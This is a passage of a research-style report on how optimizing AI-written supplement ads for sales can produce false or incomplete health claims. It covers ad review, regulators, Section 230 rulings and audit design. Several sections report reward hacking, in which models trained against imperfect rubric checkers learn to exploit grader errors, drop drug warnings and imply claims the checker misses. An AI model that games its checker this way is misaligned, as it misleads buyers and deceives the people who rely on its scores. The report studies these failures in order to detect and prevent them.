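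This is prompt rewriting done by hand. Chang started with a script that had already appeared in another ad and added a claim himself, before anyone had clicked on his ad. Clicks and sales could then determine whether other people copied it.

A job listing for the brand suggests that this copying was routine. The job was to make ten AI videos a day from "preset scripts", using "proven formulas designed to maximize reach". The videos were also supposed to be "compliant". The listing didn't describe how the company had tested its formulas. Creators received a commission on each sale, so they were rewarded for whatever persuaded buyers, as El and Zou's models were.

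Humann, a competitor, sued Ambrosia Brands in February 2026. Humann alleges that Ambrosia used a private chat server to coach creators to make AI-generated ads, including ads with fake doctors. Ambrosia responds that Humann has not shown that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what the creators did. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it didn't use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

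The deception was largely intentional if Humann is right, but the case fits the theory of selection better if Ambrosia is. A company that only pays commissions can end up with false claims it never requested, because many creators try different scripts and others copy the ones that earn money. The creators may still know that their doctors are fake, so individual ads may be intentionally deceptive even if the company didn't ask for the false claims.

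AI makes this kind of trial and error cheap. A Chinese agency told the New York Times that its 40 employees make about 1,200 AI videos a day at about $10 each, for products ranging from supplements to toys. At that price, the hundred drafts in the theory section's example would cost about $1,000. The agency declined to show reporters any supplement ads, citing its contracts, but acknowledged that health products need extra caution on TikTok. It did not describe how it chose among its videos, so the volume alone doesn't show that it tests them.

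### Whether claims grow stronger over time

No advertiser in these reports says it strengthened its health claims because stronger versions sold better. No one seems to have published a series of ads from one seller that shows claims growing stronger as results came in, either. Such a series would be much better evidence of optimization than a collection of shocking ads from a single month.

A researcher could start by rating how misleading each of a seller's ads is, without knowing how often it ran. If the false claims appeared in the first week and stayed about as strong, the seller probably chose them. If early ads were mostly accurate, the few misleading ones got more impressions, and the next batch contained more claims similar to those in the misleading ads, selection would be the better explanation.

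Suppose 30% of the ads a seller launches in January are misleading, and those ads receive 50% of the impressions. The odds that an impression goes to a misleading ad are then 2.3 times what they would be if every ad ran equally often. A seller can raise a favorite ad's budget regardless of its results, so a researcher would also have to check whether more than 30% of February's new ads are misleading. Removals complicate the comparison, because if a platform quickly takes down cure claims, the ads that remain can look milder than the ones the seller drafted.

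The necessary records are hard to find for the United States, which former employees describe as Kilo's main market. Meta's public library drops commercial ads there once they stop running, according to Resemble AI, so the losing versions disappear. Meta also publishes how often each ad appeared in the EU, but no comparable US figures. The European data are better suited to this test, and the Kilo sample already contains about 32,000 ads from October 2024 to June 2026.

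## Tests of constraints on the ad-writing model

A seller that optimizes ads for sales can still try to stop its model from making unsupported claims, either by restricting what the model writes or by scoring honest ads higher. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on supplement ads with real buyers, so most of the evidence comes from medical answers, customer service and simulated shopping.

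### Limits and penalties

Tannenbaum proposes an objective for AI sales agents that uses both limits and penalties, though he hasn't tested it. The agent should maximize

qualified progress − λ × misrepresented actions

while keeping claim support and product fit above chosen minimums and consumer harm below a chosen maximum. Progress toward a sale counts only if the sale suits the customer and the agent has the authority to do what it offers. Telling a customer that no product meets their needs is often the correct decision.

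In this formula, λ sets the size of the penalty for misrepresentation, so an agent gains by misrepresenting what it can do whenever the extra sales are worth more than the penalty. The minimums and the maximum are hard limits, so no number of sales can make up for breaking them.

The difference matters most when a false claim sells very well. Suppose a platform shows three magnesium ads 10,000 times each, and the seller subtracts five sales from the score of any ad with an unsupported claim. The sales figures are invented, and real cure claims may sell less well.

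| Ad | Sales | Score with penalty | Score with hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| "Energy back in seven days" | 15 | 10 | Rejected |
| "Cures migraine" | 30 | 25 | Rejected |

The penalty eliminates the milder exaggeration, but the cure claim still scores highest by a clear margin. Any penalty below 18 sales would fail in the same way, and the seller can't know in advance how many sales the most successful false claim will produce. The penalty in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* had the same weakness, because the gain from an invented claim that moved the juror far enough still outweighed the penalty.

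A hard limit avoids the problem only if it applies to every ad. If the seller required 95% of its ads to have support, one ad in twenty could still promise a cure, and the optimizer would place those ads where they sold the most. Tannenbaum doesn't specify whether his limits apply to each conversation or to the average across conversations.

Hard limits are also difficult to train with. When every draft fails, all the drafts get the same score, so training can't favor the ones that came closest to passing. At Baidu, Wang and colleagues first wrote their problem as maximizing conversions subject to minimum levels of quality and variety. They considered this too hard to solve directly at scale, so they turned the minimums into rewards. About 6% of the resulting ads still failed the platform's screening. A seller could use rewards to make most drafts acceptable and a hard limit to reject the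 rest.

Precise penalties may also reduce sales less. When the Baidu team penalized risky words and overused phrases where they occurred, instead of lowering the whole ad's score, the predicted conversion rate rose from 0.184% to 0.203% and the content score stayed about the same.

### When points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares ways of combining many requirements into one score. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, and another language model graded each answer against a rubric, a checklist of criteria worth points. The score is usually the sum of the points, so an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones.

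Before any training, the researchers edited 300 answers to see how the changes affected their rubric scores. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. An ad graded this way could therefore score higher after dropping its warning about osteoporosis drugs and mentioning an extra nutrient.

The researchers then trained the model with different scoring methods. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer includes clear advice to seek emergency care.

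| Scoring method | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points add up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria grouped, with credit only for complete groups | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the researchers scored answers by adding up points, the model answered "My baby has a fever" in almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question. Grouping the criteria recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, and giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one all-or-nothing test, about two-thirds of the batches of answers got identical scores, the same training problem that hard limits create.

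Even the grouped version gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model. Groups still added up, so the model could gain by writing more.

### Approved claims and retrieved evidence

The strictest option is to let the model choose only from a list of approved claims. The EU list has ten for magnesium. If each ad uses one or two of them, there are 55 combinations, few enough for a pharmacist to read.

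A list of approved claims rules out "cures migraine" but not the risk-omitting ad, because that ad's only statement about magnesium is on the EU list. Each entry would also need to include any warning it needs, so that the claim about bones always appeared with a line about osteoporosis drugs. Click tests could still favor whichever approved phrase makes people overestimate the benefit most. The seller would also have to restrict the headline and picture, which can add claims of their own.

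If the model may reword approved claims, something has to check that the new wording means the same thing. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) tested whether language models recognize health claims from the British and EU registers in different languages. It used only authorized claims, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The test would be much better for advertising if it also included the claims that regulators rejected.

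A more flexible method is to retrieve relevant documents and tell the model to rely on them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, describe a system that answers advertisers' questions at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They trained its model with four rewards:

faithfulness + style + 2 × safety + 2 × valid links

A language model determined the faithfulness reward by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Human experts then checked the system's answers to 3,000 questions for unsupported content. They found it in 0.47% of answers (about 14) from a model that had only imitated good examples, and in 0.13% (about 4) after training with the rewards. In a two-week live test against an older system, the share of invented links fell from 0.0041% to 0.0003%.

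These rates are very low, but the assistant had nothing to sell, so no reward favored exaggeration. It also did much worse on a separate test in which the documents didn't contain the answer, where training raised its accuracy from 45% to 53%. A supplement seller with no trials of its product is in the same position, because the correct answer to "Does it help with migraines?" is that the documents don't show it.

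Retrieval also can't fix a one-sided collection of documents. If the seller supplies one favorable study and leaves out three unfavorable ones, an ad that accurately reflects the supplied study can still mislead.

### How accurate claim checkers are

A claim checker is a program, often another language model, that compares an ad with evidence or rules. It can serve as a filter that blocks bad ads after the model has written them, or as part of the training reward, where it lowers the model's score for writing them.

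*A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (2026) describes a typical filter. One step selects the requirements that seem relevant to a piece of marketing, and the next checks the text against each one and explains any violation. If the selection step omits the rule on drug interactions, the later step does not check for a missing warning.

Specific rules can make a large difference to what a checker detects. In an example from the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), a checker described a promotion for an unapproved cancer drug as a discussion of alternative treatments, even though the promotion made miraculous claims based on anecdotes. With explicit rules against promoting experimental drugs and relying on anecdotes, it identified both violations. This single example doesn't establish the checker's overall accuracy.

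No one seems to have published error rates for checkers on supplement ads. The closest figures are in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested language models as graders of medical answers by comparing each grader's verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models.

| Checker | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
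|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The percentages are shares of all criteria. Newer models may do better, but the panel was also made up of language models, so it could share some of the checkers' mistakes. Checking an ad may also be harder than checking whether an answer contains a particular piece of advice, because the checker has to work out what the ad implies.

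### What a model learns from its checker

These error rates are for text that no one had optimized to pass the checker. Mahmoud and colleagues then trained models against two of the checkers, GPT-4o mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

With GPT-4o mini, the share of the model's apparent new successes that were checker mistakes rose from 39% to 65% in the medical experiment. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A wrong pass earns the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces whatever produced it.

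The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong passes from their medical and science experiments by cause. Three of the common ones would matter for the magnesium ad:

| Mistake | Share of wrong passes | How it could happen with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| The text meets only one part of a requirement | 32.9% | The ad warns about antibiotics but not osteoporosis drugs |
| The checker infers something the text never states | 17.9% | The checker treats "Ask your pharmacist" as a warning about interactions |
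| A necessary reason, contrast or qualification is missing | 16.6% | The ad promises less fatigue without limiting the promise to people with a deficiency |

All three let an ad leave out information that a buyer needs. The better checker made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Using a better checker therefore reduces the number of omissions that get through without eliminating any particular kind.

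A checker can also make the opposite mistake and miss a claim that an ad implies but doesn't state. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this, but the same pressure would apply. If the checker rejects "cures migraine" and passes "Remember life before migraines?", and both sell well, training will favor the question. The seller would then see fewer rejected ads, but buyers would get much the same message.

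Even a perfect checker can't fix an incomplete list of requirements. In the medical experiment with the better checker, judge models given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of questions. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

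The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only about 9% was for making correct statements or avoiding something undesirable. An ad checklist that requires a dose, an approved claim and a disclaimer has the same imbalance. The model could include all three and still suggest that the capsule replaces a prescription.

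Sellers can look for this problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to regrade answers every 20 training steps, and measures how many answers the judge rejects after the training checker passed them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a checker known biases to study how models exploit them. An advertiser could do the same with a checker that ignores missing drug warnings, then measure how quickly the warnings disappear from the model's ads.

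### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Another approach is to measure what a reader believes after seeing the ad, which could catch implied claims that a sentence-by-sentence check misses. Abdulhai and colleagues used such a measure in their conversations between house sellers and buyers. A language model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house, and the researchers calculated

(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before) ÷ number of seller's messages

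Across 60 conversations from four tasks, this measure correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive each conversation was, compared with 0.61 for a simple count of false statements.

The 77.6% reduction in misleading buyers, described earlier, came from a model that seems to have been trained only to avoid misleading them, with no reward for persuading them to visit. Other versions are more informative for a seller who wants both:

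| Training | Task score | Misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Rewarded for task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded for task success and honesty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Rewarded for honesty only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The models in the third and fourth rows were trained with the same algorithm. Adding honesty to the reward lowered the misleading score by about a third without reducing task success. Training a model to imitate filtered conversations did slightly better on both measures, so a seller might get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning. Scores varied widely between conversations, none of which involved a real house purchase.

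A seller could test an ad by asking simulated readers the same questions before and after they see it. One question might be whether it is safe to take magnesium with osteoporosis drugs. An ad that tells people over 60 to take a magnesium capsule "with your other pills" would probably make their answers less accurate, even if it never mentions those drugs.

An ad that said nothing about other pills would leave the simulated readers' answers unchanged and score zero. A seller that rejected only ads with positive scores would accept it, but training for the lowest possible score would favor an ad with a clear warning. Both methods require someone to think of the question about osteoporosis drugs, and the simulated readers must misunderstand ads in the same ways people do.

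### Rewards based on later outcomes

Sellers could also wait for refunds or complaints before deciding which ads did well. Liang and colleagues used a simulated version of this, called hindsight training, for their shopping assistant. The simulated shoppers learned how their purchase turned out before they judged the assistant.

The method works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said. Even if the simulation contains errors, the assistant can't gain by exaggerating, because a more enthusiastic description doesn't change the product the shopper receives.

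The regret rates given earlier came from the researchers' test with people, who chose whether to keep or return the product, so the rates resemble refund rates. The researchers also rated how well purchases suited the buyer on a scale from −1 to 1. Purchases averaged −0.16 with the assistant trained on immediate reactions and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight feedback. The hindsight training used only shopping conversations, but it also raised a similar model's average score on a general test of hallucination from 0.44 to 0.50.

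Real refunds are a weak signal for supplements. A simulation that showed buyers what trials had found would have to take those findings from the research, not the ad. Where nobody has run a good trial, the simulation would have no true outcome to reveal, but it could still show buyers that the evidence doesn't exist.

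## Review, audits and law outside the model

The safeguards in the previous section only help if the seller wants honest ads. Otherwise, the platform has to catch false claims before an ad runs, or a regulator, competitor or researcher has to find them afterwards. Most of these checks cover one ad at a time, so they can lead to a false claim being removed but rarely reveal whether the seller's optimizer is producing more of them.

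### Review before an ad runs

Meta reviews ads mainly with automated tools, according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. Review starts before an ad runs and usually takes less than 24 hours. It can cover the ad's text, images, video, targeting and linked page. Meta acknowledges that it may miss violations, and it holds advertisers responsible for following its policies and the law.

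Meta describes no step in its ad review where a supplement seller submits evidence. Its tools can reject "cures migraine" as a forbidden kind of claim, but they have little basis for determining whether trials support a more modest one. Meta may also reject some ads for reasons unrelated to evidence. It doesn't let ads imply knowledge of a reader's medical conditions, so it might reject "Remember life before migraines?" as too personal. A seller could then make the same promise with "I remember life before migraines."

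Sellers can edit a rejected ad and submit it again as a new one. PPC Land reports that by the end of 2025, Google reviewed most new responsive search ads (which it assembles from an advertiser's headlines and descriptions) at the moment of submission. Instant review keeps bad ads from running while they wait for a decision, but it also quickly shows sellers which wordings pass. If review catches 90% of cure claims, a seller who submits fifty differently worded versions of one will get five through on average.

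Platforms can suspend an advertiser's account as well as remove the ad. Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Google blocked and removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025*. The threat of suspension makes trial and error riskier for an established brand than for a seller who can easily open another account.

### What ad libraries show

Meta removes US commercial ads from its public Ad Library when they stop running, but keeps political ads there for seven years. A researcher who wants to follow a supplement seller therefore has to keep copying its ads.

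The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to keep a searchable repository of ads. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the repository must show details including who paid for an ad, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached in each country. These records can show which version of an ad reached the most people, but they don't include clicks or sales, or identify which versions the advertiser tested against each other.

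Some ad repositories have also worked badly. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking several DSA rules, partly because its ad repository was opaque and unreliable, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. TikTok resolved a similar investigation by promising to update its repository faster and show each ad in full, with its links, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The links matter for health ads because the boldest claims may be on the page an ad links to, as with the Kilo ads that led to fake news articles.

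### The UK regulator's monitoring

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded regulator, collects ads itself. Its Active Ad Monitoring system captures ads from social media, search engines and websites, then uses AI to find those relevant to a particular topic and flag possible violations. ASA staff review the flagged ads and decide what to do.

The ASA's AI monitoring system scanned nearly 60 million ads in 2025 and supported 36 projects, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the ASA and CAP, the committee that writes the UK's advertising code. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* reports that the system led to 68 formal rulings, 23% of all those the ASA published. The ASA's work as a whole, including its responses to complaints, led advertisers to change or remove 22,383 ads.

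The best accuracy figures come from a trial on alcohol ads in the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025). A language model checked nearly 6,000 ads against the UK's alcohol rules, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged. About 40% of those had possible problems. The ASA then checked a sample of unflagged ads and estimated that the model had caught about 65% of all problem ads. The model did best on clear-cut rules and worst on those that required judgment.

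Supplement ads would test a review process on both checking claims and spotting omissions. Checking whether a claim is on the authorized list is fairly mechanical, but noticing that an ad should have mentioned a drug interaction is not.

The monitoring has already found misleading health ads. A Facebook ad running in February 2025 claimed that a supplement called AURA7 supported children with autism by improving their mood and cognition. The ASA published its ruling that December. In March 2026, it banned five supplement ads over claims about menopause and polycystic ovary syndrome, according to Sky News' *Five food supplement ads banned over women's health claims* (2026). Two of the companies never answered the ASA's questions. In May, the ASA ruled against a supplement seller that promised "Stubborn weight gone. Guaranteed", according to Gordons' *ASA ruling on food supplement company*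 (2026).

A ruling that takes ten months may be more useful as a precedent than for stopping a campaign. The ASA's 2025 rulings on weight-loss injections, for example, established that an ad can break the ban on promoting prescription drugs to the public without naming a drug, such as by showing part of an injection pen.

### Enforcement in the United States

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, is the US advertising industry's self-regulator. Many of its cases begin when one company challenges another's ads, and compliance with its decisions is voluntary. BBB National Programs' *Annual Report National Advertising Division 2025* (2026) mentions many challenges to health claims.

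In August 2026, a NAD vice president said that a virtual persona "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits", according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). By this reasoning, a testimonial from an AI-generated customer is false even if the product works. The statement applies to ads like the one in which an invented woman shows her progress while taking beetroot, though it was not a ruling.

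NAD also holds companies responsible for claims that others make on their behalf. The law firm Katten describes a case in which a hot tub manufacturer argued that it had not authorized its dealers' energy-saving claims and had asked the dealers to remove them. NAD found that this wasn't enough. A supplement brand that pays creators a commission could expect a similar finding.

The FTC can impose binding orders, although the payments can be small. In July 2025, the telehealth company NextMed agreed to pay $150,000 over its ads for weight-loss programs. According to Inside Privacy, the company had claimed that members lost an average of 53 pounds and 23% of their body weight. The FTC also accused it of posting fake reviews, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Uses Its Consumer Protection Powers to Regulate Sellers of GLP-1s*. If a seller faces a 1% chance of such a settlement, its expected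 payment is $1,500.

Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* notes that this was the FTC's first complaint about health or weight-loss claims under chair Andrew Ferguson. The order, which the FTC has since made final, set a more flexible standard of evidence than some earlier orders.

In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool company it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). One reversal is weak evidence of a wider policy, but it suggests that the FTC may be more willing to pursue sellers who publish false claims than companies whose tools generate them.

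The FDA began a crackdown on misleading drug ads in September 2025 and sent thousands of warning letters in the next six months, more than in the previous decade. In March 2026, it announced letters to 30 telehealth companies over compounded GLP-1 drugs, which specialty pharmacies prepare and the FDA does not review. It sent another 25 in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). Some of these companies had described their ingredients as clinically studied.

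In an early letter, the FDA told the telehealth company Hims that its claims implied its products were the same as an approved drug. Hims replied that it states on its website that the products are not approved (Fortune, 2025). The dispute shows how an ad can imply something that a company denies in a disclosure elsewhere. The FDA's letters covered companies' claims about drugs, not how they wrote or tested their ads, and supplements are subject to different rules.

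### What an AI label does not fix

Two new laws require some ads to disclose their use of AI. New York's has applied since June 9, 2026, and covers "synthetic performers". *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (Protzmann, 2026) defines these as AI-generated or digitally created human characters that aren't recognizable as real people. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2 and covers deepfakes and some other AI-generated content. According to Rijo, both laws put most of the duty on whoever makes or uses the ad, not the platform.

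Resemble AI found almost no mention of AI in the text of the ads it collected in September 2026, after both laws took effect. The ads didn't necessarily break either law, because neither covers every altered picture and some labels may have been in the images. But none of the 971 files the company checked had metadata about their origin.

Even a seller who discloses AI use can mislead people. The website for ShroomIQ, a children's supplement, showed five experts holding the product, including an "ADHD & Cognitive Development Specialist". The seller disclosed at the bottom of the page that some of the names and people were AI-generated. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decided that shoppers would still see an endorsement by doctors, which UK rules forbid in supplement ads even if the doctors are real. Natural Newsdesk's *ASA issues latest ruling on children’s supplement claims*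 (2026) reported the decision in May.

The same ruling shows how context changes the meaning of a claim. ShroomIQ advertised "Daily Focus Support", and its customer testimonials mentioned ADHD. The ASA concluded many readers would take the phrase to mean that the gummies could relieve ADHD symptoms. On a separate page, ShroomIQ listed studies of the ingredients and said it did not claim the same results, but the ASA found this didn't remove the impression.

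Parents would have learned from a clearer AI label that the doctors were invented, but not whether the gummies help children concentrate. New York's law wouldn't apply to a text ad with the claim "cures migraine", because it has no performer.

### When the platform's tool writes the claim

Sellers must have evidence for their claims no matter which tool wrote them. Industry experts make the same point about AI-generated spokespeople in Stern's *When the influencer isn’t real* (2026).

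Whether the platform is also liable is less clear. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, but not for content the services helped create or develop. Federal courts that cover California test whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content illegal, according to the post *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* on Tushnet's blog (2026).

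The main recent cases involve investment scams. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had bought Chinese penny stocks alleged that scammers used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to generate text and images for their ads. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted in March 2026 that the scammers had inspired the wording, but he called it "still the creation of Meta". Eric Goldman's blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) follows this case and several related ones:

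| Ruling | What Meta allegedly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Forrest*, 2024 | Optimized ads to increase engagement and offered generative AI tools | Section 230 did not end the case |
| *Bouck*, March 2026 | Generated text and images for the ads | Section 230 did not end the case |
| *Suddeth*, March 2026 | Spread ads that scammers had written | Section 230 barred the claims |
| *Bouck*, June 2026 | Generated text and images for the ads | Securities law barred the claims |
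| *Daigneau* and *Irving*, July 2026 | Helped create, optimize and target the ads | Securities law barred the claims |

The argument for holding the platform liable is that the seller didn't write the new words. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 doesn't cover anything new a model adds. The earlier *Forrest* ruling may go further. According to the *Bouck* opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the *Forrest* court accepted that optimizing an ad's appearance for engagement was enough to defeat the Section 230 defense at an early stage.

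The argument for Meta is that the scammers chose the fraud and that its tool would have expanded an honest message just as readily. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, also object that Seeborg went too far. They call it unprecedented to treat text that an advertiser generates with a platform's tool as the platform's own creation, and argue that he could have ruled more narrowly that Meta had contributed to the ads. Under that narrower ruling, Meta might be liable for helping with a fraud rather than for the false statement itself.

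Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* describes the resulting line as between targeting an ad and transforming it. A bandit algorithm that gives more budget to a seller's most-clicked ad would probably be protected, but a tool that turned "magnesium for tired people" into "energy back in seven days" probably would not, because the tool added the false claim. The hardest case may be a tool that only improves the wording of a cure claim the seller typed in.

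The *Bouck* plaintiffs eventually lost because a federal statute bars many state-law class actions over securities. That statute wouldn't apply to people who bought a supplement, so a health case could raise the Section 230 question again. The buyers would still have to prove that the platform was at fault and, for some claims, that it knew about the fraud. Seeborg wrote that "even a cursory look" at the stock ads would have aroused suspicion, but many misleading supplement ads wouldn't look suspicious at a glance. He also rejected Meta's excuse that software had reviewed the ads, and Eric Goldman's blog criticizes him for not properly considering when a company knows about content its software has processed.

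All of these rulings came from trial courts and concerned allegations, so no court has yet established what Meta's tool actually wrote.

### An audit of the optimizer

Auditors could find out how optimization affects health claims by comparing ads for the same products before and after it. They would first prepare an evidence file for each product, including unfavorable trials and necessary warnings, and then freeze the files so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results.

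An audit could run two copies of the ad-writing system through the same several rounds of optimization, one with its real click results and the other with its click results shuffled at random among its ads. This comparison, which El and Zou's experiment lacked, would separate the effect of selecting for clicks from the effect of repeated rewriting or training.

People would then label the ads in random order without knowing which system wrote each one or when. They would compare express claims such as "cures migraine" with the evidence file. To find implied claims, ordinary readers would write down what they thought each ad promised, and experts would check those promises and look for missing warnings.

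AI could do part of the work of auditing ads. *Evaluating AI Models for Food and Alcohol Advertisement Classification Against Human Benchmarks* found that models agreed with dieticians more than 90% of the time on simpler features of ads, but less often on features such as marketing strategy. Auditors could therefore use a model to find health claims and have people judge what the claims imply.

The number of ads matters because misleading ones may be rare. To compare two rates, p and q, each group needs about

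(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

ads. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 ads per group. With the 1,024 pitches in each of El and Zou's test runs, auditors could reliably detect only a rise from 2% to about 4.1%.

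| What the audit must detect | Ads needed per group |
|---|---|
| Rise from 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| The same rise, with 20 similar ads per product | 7,500 |
| The same rise, with an imperfect AI checker doing the labeling | 22,000 |
| Rise from 2% to 11% | 110 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.05 between the labels of ads for the same product. Using the same products in every group should offset some of the correlation's effect. The third row assumes a checker that catches 65% of misleading ads and wrongly flags 4% of the others, which are roughly the rates the ASA's trial implies if about 4% of the ads had problems. The share of ads flagged would rise from 5.2% to 5.8%, which is much harder to distinguish from chance.

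The last row shows the value of repeated rounds. If misleading ads got 1.2 times as many clicks, as in the theory section's example, their share of impressions would rise from 2% to about 11% in ten rounds. Auditors should choose the main comparison in advance, because checking every round and reporting the worst one would produce too many false alarms.

They should also weight ads by impressions, since an ad that a million people see can do more harm than one that a hundred see. The weighted share is

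impressions of misleading ads ÷ impressions of all ads

If this share rises while the unweighted share of misleading ads does not, the model is not writing more misleading ads, but the ones it writes are reaching more people.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If a tenth of the ads receive nine-tenths of the impressions, a random sample of 3,800 ads gives about the same precision as 470 equally popular ones. Auditors can avoid most of this loss by sampling impressions instead of ads, so that an ad with twice as many impressions is twice as likely to be sampled.

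### Who could carry it out

Platforms have the most useful records, including the ad versions that lost in testing, the clicks on each version and the text their own tools suggested. They can also rerun an older version of an ad-writing model. A large advertiser has its own campaign results and could audit its own prompts, but it usually can't see how the platform trained the tool.

Outsiders can see much less. In the EU, they can sample ads by how many people each one reached, if the repository works, but they can't match those ads to clicks. The DSA also gives researchers a right to certain platform data, and the Commission fined X partly for obstructing that access. In the United States, outsiders can mostly see only the ads that are still running. The ASA collects ads itself, so it can study them without relying on a platform's library, but it can't tell which ones sold best.

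A researcher could test whether a platform's ad tool adds false claims, without publishing any ads, by entering accurate fact sheets and counting the unsupported claims in its suggestions. To find out whether training on clicks caused the tool to add them, the researcher would also need to test the version from before that training, which only the platform has.
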